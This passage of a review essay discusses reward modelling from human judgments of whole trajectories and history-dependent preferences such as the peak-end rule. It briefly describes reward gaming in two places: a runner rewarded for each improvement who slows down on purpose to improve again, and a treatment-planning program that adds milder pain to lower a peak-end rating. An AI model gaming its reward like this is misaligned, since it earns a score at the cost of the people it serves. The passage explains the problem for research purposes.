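Chance makes some of these rules harder to calculate. Suppose each of two days is equally likely to score 0 or 10, independently of the other. Each day's expected score is 5, so the maximum of the expected scores is 5. But there is a 75 percent chance that at least one day scores 10, so the expected maximum is 7.5. Tang and colleagues point out that an early method for maximising the peak wrongly treated these two quantities as equal.

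Their approach keeps the states small unless the best choice depends on rewards the program has already received, as it does with a lifetime average.

### How much of the past a preference needs

Some people's tastes change with experience. For example, a person used to a high salary may enjoy an ordinary one less. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, studies how much of such a person's past we need to know to predict their preferences about the future.

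Haskell considers decisions about consumption over a fixed number of periods, and gives conditions under which we can merge two histories into one state. The current external circumstances must be the same, and the person must give each possible plan for the future the same value after either history. If the same thing happens next after both, the two longer histories must also meet these conditions. Haskell proves that merging histories in this way makes the smallest addition to the external state that still lets us work out the person's preferences one period at a time.

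Suppose a person's enjoyment each day is her consumption minus half of the previous day's. If she consumed nothing the day before, (1, 2, 3) gives her 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 4.5 and (3, 2, 1) gives her 3 + 0.5 + 0 = 3.5. We can merge histories into one state if they end with the same level of consumption. With three possible levels a day, there are about 3.5 billion histories after 20 days, but only three states. A time-weighted sum of consumption also represents this preference, since the total is half of each of the first two days' consumption plus all of the last day's. If she minded drops more than she enjoyed rises, time weights would no longer be enough, but we would still need only three states.

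Not every preference shrinks like this. In the worst case no two histories merge, and the state gets larger with every period.

Haskell also shows when we can separate memories that affect what a person expects from memories that affect what she enjoys. This matters for the wage surveys because someone who has watched her salary fall may expect it to keep falling, or she may enjoy her present salary less because she remembers a better one. Only the second would be a preference about the sequence itself.

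His theorem doesn't cover judgments about whole lives, because of one of its axioms. If two plans differ in what a person consumes today, but she will consider her situation tomorrow equally good under both, the axiom requires her to prefer the plan with more consumption today. This makes sense if tomorrow's evaluation concerns only the future. If it concerned her whole life, it would already include today's consumption, so the two plans would be equally good.

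The conditions for merging histories are still useful for such judgments. Suppose a procedure lasts exactly ten minutes and a patient cares only about its peak-end rating. Before each minute begins, we can merge all histories with the same worst pain so far. The latest pain doesn't matter, because the procedure won't end there. When the length is uncertain, we have to keep track of both the worst pain and the latest pain.

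### Rewarding improvement without rewarding relapse

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare ways of representing goals to languages. Different reward functions can produce the same ranking of policies, just as different sentences can mean the same thing. On this view, the ranking is what the rewards mean, and a single reward number has no meaning by itself. Abel and Ho also suggest that the field may have chosen its usual way of combining rewards partly because it makes values easy to calculate, much as economists adopted discounted utility for its simplicity.

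Their review compares several alternatives by what they can express and whether they work with dynamic programming, the step-by-step method behind the Bellman equation. Temporal logic is the most promising for preferences about order. It can describe patterns in time, such as "no relapse after the first recovery", and a program can check that one by tracking only whether a recovery has happened yet. Temporal logic can express more than Markov rewards, and it works with dynamic programming. But a pattern like this is either present or absent, so temporal logic doesn't specify how much total well-being someone should give up for it. Goals with strict priorities, such as using the ending only to break ties, can also express more than Markov rewards, but Abel and Ho list them as not supporting dynamic programming.

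They also describe a runner training for a marathon whose goal is to run faster each day than the day before. If she gets a reward for each improvement and no penalty for slowing down, she does best by slowing down repeatedly so that she can improve again. Suppose her speed can be 5 or 6. Running at 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 6 earns three points, while reaching 6 on the second day and staying there earns one.

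Taking away a point for each drop gives both patterns a score of 1, because the rises and falls now cancel and leave only her last speed minus her first. Abel and Ho use the example to explain a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues that intermediate rewards may change which behaviour is best unless they cancel out in this way.

If each drop subtracts two points instead of one, the rises and falls no longer cancel. The runner who keeps slowing down scores −1 and the steady one still scores 1. The state only has to include the previous day's speed.

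## Reward models fitted to people's judgments of whole trajectories

It is easy to make mistakes when writing rewards by hand, as in the example of the runner who slows down on purpose. Many programmers therefore infer rewards from people's judgments. They show someone two short clips of a program's behaviour, such as a simulated robot walking, and ask which is better. After hundreds of comparisons, they fit a reward model, which gives each step a reward so that the preferred clips tend to have higher totals.

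People sometimes choose the clip with the lower total, so the method treats their choices as partly random. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two clips, the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, is

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the rewards in two clips total 3 and 2, the model gives a 73 percent chance that a person will choose the first clip, and if the totals are equal, the chance is 50 percent. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make people's choices most probable.

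The rewards are usually Markov, so two clips with the same steps in a different order have equal totals, and the formula predicts a tie. If nearly everyone prefers the clip that improves, that preference counts as noise in the model unless the state includes information about the time step or the past.

Comparing clips of different lengths can cause a worse problem. Suppose people judge by the peak-end rule and prefer three minutes of pain rated 8, 8 and 5 to two minutes rated 8 and 8. A model that adds up Markov rewards can fit this preference only by giving a positive reward to a minute of pain rated 5. Training a program on that reward would reinforce prolonging mild pain.

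Researchers usually ask people to compare clips of equal length, but these comparisons don't determine the value of extra time. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that adding the same amount to every reward raises both clips' totals equally, so the predicted choice stays the same. A program that maximizes total reward will leave a maze quickly if each step earns −1 and never leave if each step earns +1, but both rewards predict the same choices between clips of equal length.

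Researchers still score trajectories by summing the rewards of their steps. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) uses a plain sum to score a drone's flight. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) fit a discounted sum to 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot. With their discount factor of 0.9, the tenth step counts only 39 percent as much as the first. If people gave the ending extra weight, this model would be wrong in the opposite direction, because it gives later steps less weight. The model also penalises sudden changes in reward between steps, which makes a single intense moment harder to represent.

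### Judging a clip by where it leads

Knox and colleagues tested whether people choose between clips by the sum of their rewards, using 1,812 comparisons by 50 people recruited online. The participants first learned a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. The reward is −1 for a step on ordinary road, 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. The researchers had set these rewards themselves, so they knew each clip's total.

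They suspected that people also consider the van's position at the start and end of a clip. The value of a position is the total reward the van could still earn from there with the best possible driving. A clip's regret is how much of that value the driving wastes:

regret = value at the start − (total reward in the clip + value at the end)

Suppose the van is 10 steps from its destination on ordinary road, a position worth 50 − 9 = 41. In one clip it drives three steps towards the destination, and in another it drives three steps away. The rewards in each clip total −3. The first clip ends at a position worth 44 and has a regret of 0, while the second ends at one worth 38 and has a regret of 6. A model based on total reward predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, whereas one based on regret predicts that they will almost always choose the first.

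The participants did consider position. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, they tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. The regret model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57 percent (average error 0.57), compared with 54 percent for the sum model (0.62) and 50 percent for guessing (0.69). Regret predicted choices better than the sum, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

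A clip gets credit for ending in a better position than it started in because a better position means more reward still to come. Even someone who cares only about total reward should therefore prefer the clip that leaves the van closer to its destination. That choice could look like a preference for sequences that improve, though it doesn't depend on how good the ending felt. Frederick and Loewenstein had the same worry about survey respondents who imagine how a sequence will continue.

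The participants also learned that the goal was to maximise the van's earnings, which are a sum, so the experiment can't test whether their own values add up over time. In a game without chance, summed reward and regret make the same predictions about two clips that start in the same place and both continue until the game is over. The result is evidence against summed reward as a model of how people judge unfinished behaviour, but not against additive objectives.

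*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on this result when simulating human judgments, and compares complete trajectories to avoid the problem with unfinished clips. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) also build on it in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, where they apply regret to written reasoning. They argue that a person who reads half a solution imagines how it will continue, so the same half may seem good to an optimist and bad to a pessimist. They calculate the regret of a step from how the program that wrote it would probably continue, whereas Knox and colleagues assume the best possible continuation. Kim and colleagues report better results on mathematical benchmarks and human preference data, but a training method can work well without accurately describing how raters think.

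### Reward models with a memory

Early and colleagues used scores for whole trajectories to train networks that learn rewards together with a hidden state, which can stand for what an observer remembers. One version predicts the score of the trajectory so far and takes each step's reward to be the change in that prediction. This construction can turn any value into a sum, but they found that the rewards it produced were often poor, probably because the network was never trained to predict them. They therefore also built networks that produce each step's reward directly and add the rewards up.

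The researchers tested the networks on five tasks. In one, a treasure takes a point from the program at each step for the first 50 steps and adds a point at each step afterwards. In another, the treasure is worth nothing until the program has collected a key. The networks recovered such rules accurately with a memory of two numbers. The researchers calculated all the scores from known rules, so the experiments show that a network can learn a history-dependent reward but don't test whether people judge that way.

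Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used comparisons made by people. Their model gives a clip the score

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each reward r depends on everything up to that step and each weight w depends on the whole clip. This is flexible enough to include the peak-end rule. For pains of (8, 8, 5), weights of ½, 0 and ½ give 6.5. The weights in their network always add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average, although this makes little difference when all the clips are equally long.

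The researchers then trained programs on the fitted rewards. In four tasks where an ant-like robot had to get through a maze, the programs scored an average of 49 with this model, 20 with a Markov reward and 24 with a memory network like Early's. They scored 59 with the true reward. In four tasks with a robot arm, they averaged 75 with this model, 73 with the Markov reward and 69 with the memory network, so memory alone didn't reliably help.

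It's hard to infer much about human judgment from these scores. The researchers made the human comparisons themselves. The model also did well when a computer compared the clips by adding up Markov rewards, so part of its advantage must come from better learning rather than a more accurate picture of people. In the two clips the paper examines closely, the largest weights fell where the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. Those moments affect whether it will reach the goal, so people may again have been looking ahead.

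Some judgments depend on history because the goal does, not because memory is biased. The researchers also trained a simulated robot to do double backflips. Training with a Markov reward failed because the reward has to depend on how many rotations the robot has already completed.

Researchers have since focused more on how to learn history-dependent rewards than on whether people's judgments require them. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) replaces human judges entirely with an automaton, a simple machine that tracks which parts of a task the program has completed in the right order. The automaton ranks trajectories by how far they got through the task. Adding its record to the state makes the reward Markov.

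### Peak bias in the learning program

A program can also come to favour peaks when its rewards are correct. Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026), in *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, trained a small neural network to estimate the value of two paths, each ten steps long. The steady path gives a reward of 2 at every step. The peak path gives 10 at the third step, 6 at the tenth and nothing at the other steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the steady path is worth 16.05 and the peak path 12.81.

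The network corrects its estimates using prediction errors. An eligibility trace extends each correction to earlier states, and a number λ between 0 and 1 determines how far back the correction reaches. After 1,000 rounds of training, the network valued the peak path more highly than the steady path when λ was between about 0.15 and 0.5. Averaging can't explain this, because the steady path also has the higher average.

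Veselý and colleagues attribute the bias to the fact that all the estimates share the same network weights. In ordinary gradient descent, a larger error changes the weights more, so the surprising reward of 10 shifts them sharply and raises the estimate for the whole path. The bias disappeared when they used RMSprop, a training method that divides each change by the typical size of recent ones.

Veselý and colleagues suggest that human memory may favour peaks for a similar reason, but they collected no human data. People show the peak-end effect after a single experience, whereas the network needed many rounds of training. The evidence that people give peaks extra weight, beyond their share in the average, is also weaker than the comparison requires. One small network and one task are far too little evidence for their conclusion that the rule emerges in any system that learns in this way.

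The experiment is even less informative about endings, because the training formula weights the error at step t, counting from zero, by λᵗ. At λ = 0.3, the last step has about 0.00002 times the weight of the first, so the final reward of 6 hardly matters. The bias may also have another explanation, which is that the network learns mainly from the opening steps. Over the first three steps, rewards total 10 on the peak path and 6 on the steady path. Moving the peak to the eighth step would help distinguish the two explanations.

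If a program trained on people's comparisons starts to seek peaks in reward, the raters' preferences may not be the cause. Researchers should check whether it does the same with rewards they wrote themselves.

### Judging robots and conversations as they happen

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, use data from a study with 120 participants, covering 876 times people interrupted a robot arm to correct it. They compare two models of what leads up to an interruption. The first assumes that a person's opinion of the robot declines steadily until they step in. The second, inspired by the peak-end rule, assumes that it rises to a peak and then drops. The first model predicted the time until the interruption with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11 seconds for the second. It was also better at inferring where the person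 wanted the robot to go.

The result isn't evidence against the peak-end rule, because the rule is about ratings made after an experience and doesn't imply that a person's opinion rises before it falls. But the result does suggest that researchers shouldn't use the rule in a model of live judgments without testing it.

In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people gave feedback while they watched a program act. They often gave very different feedback to stretches of behaviour that looked nearly identical but were at least 100 steps apart. The paper treats this as strong evidence that human feedback is inconsistent, but people may have been responding consistently to what had happened before. A mistake may deserve a lower score the second time, and a person who has grown used to good play may be harder to please. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by showing the same stretch to several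 people after the same earlier events and checking whether their feedback agrees.

Conversations with chatbots raise similar problems. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), average ratings fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 from the fifteenth turn on. The answers may have got worse, the users may have grown tired, or the people who needed long conversations may have had harder problems. These ratings are also only for single turns, and testing the peak-end rule requires a rating of the whole conversation too.

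The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) collects turn-by-turn satisfaction scores from real conversations. These could supply part of the data for such a test, which would also need overall ratings from the same users. Researchers would still have to decide what counts as a peak. *PREFAB* (2026), a paper on self-reported emotions, accepts that the peak-end rule strongly affects reports made afterwards, but notes that peaks and endings are hard to identify when events overlap.

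A stronger design would randomize the order, as the colonoscopy trial randomized the ending. A chatbot could answer five unrelated questions for each user and give its one poor answer first, third or last. The average quality would be the same in every group, so if users rated the conversation lower when the poor answer came last, the order would be the likely cause.

### A value to serve or an error to correct

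If researchers found such an effect, they would still have to decide what a program should do about it. Early and colleagues note that a person's judgment may depend on the past because of a bias, such as the peak-end rule, or because the person has good reasons that the state leaves out.

Suppose a patient rates a treatment with pains of (8, 8, 5) as better than one with pains of (8, 8). She may value a gentle ending and be willing to accept more pain for it. She may want as little total pain as possible but misremember the longer treatment. Or, like the people who watched the van, she may be judging what comes next, because a treatment that stops at 5 seems likely to leave her in less pain afterwards. Even if a model predicts her ratings perfectly, we can't tell from its accuracy which explanation is right.

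More ratings of the same kind won't show whether a person values a sequence by its peak-end score or by the sum of its moment-by-moment values. If her ratings match the peak-end score, and each rating is her value plus an error, then her value could be the peak-end score with zero error, or the sum with an error equal to the peak-end score minus the sum. Both accounts predict the same ratings for every sequence.

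A program that plans her treatment to minimise her peak-end rating can't improve its score by shortening severe pain once the pain has reached its worst level, and it can improve its score by adding milder pain at the end. This serves her if the rating expresses what she wants, but if the rating reflects a lapse of memory, the program makes her suffer more pain for a better score.

In Preference Transformer, Kim, Park and colleagues use both weights and rewards to predict which clip people prefer, but they train the program on the rewards alone. If the weights capture how people remember a clip and the rewards capture what they want, dropping the weights removes the error from memory. But the comparisons don't guarantee this division, so the weights may include some of what people want, and the rewards may include some of the error.

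Researchers can test for an error of memory by letting people replay both clips, or showing them a graph of the pain, before they choose again. A preference for the gentle ending should weaken if it came from an error of memory and persist if it is real. To test whether people are looking ahead, researchers can tell them exactly what happens after each clip and make it the same for both.

Asking people for their reasons may also help. Nayak and colleagues had people explain each choice with labels such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". Researchers could add "it ended well" and "it will probably go well from here". Someone who chooses "it ended well" may be expressing a value. But people don't always know why they prefer something, so the label should count for more if the person makes the same choice after seeing the whole record.

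Researchers could also ask people which option they prefer both before the experience, with the length and intensity of each option written out, and afterwards. If a patient prefers the shorter treatment beforehand, the longer one afterwards, and the shorter one again once she has seen the record, faulty memory probably explains the first change. If she still prefers the longer one after seeing the record, she may have learned something from the experience that the pain scores left out.

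These methods work poorly if the wrong people give the judgments. In most of these studies, the raters watch someone or something else act. A viewer may like a video of a treatment that ends calmly, but doesn't have to undergo the extra minute of treatment. The viewer's opinion may be all that matters for a robot doing backflips, but for a medical procedure, researchers need the patient's judgment.
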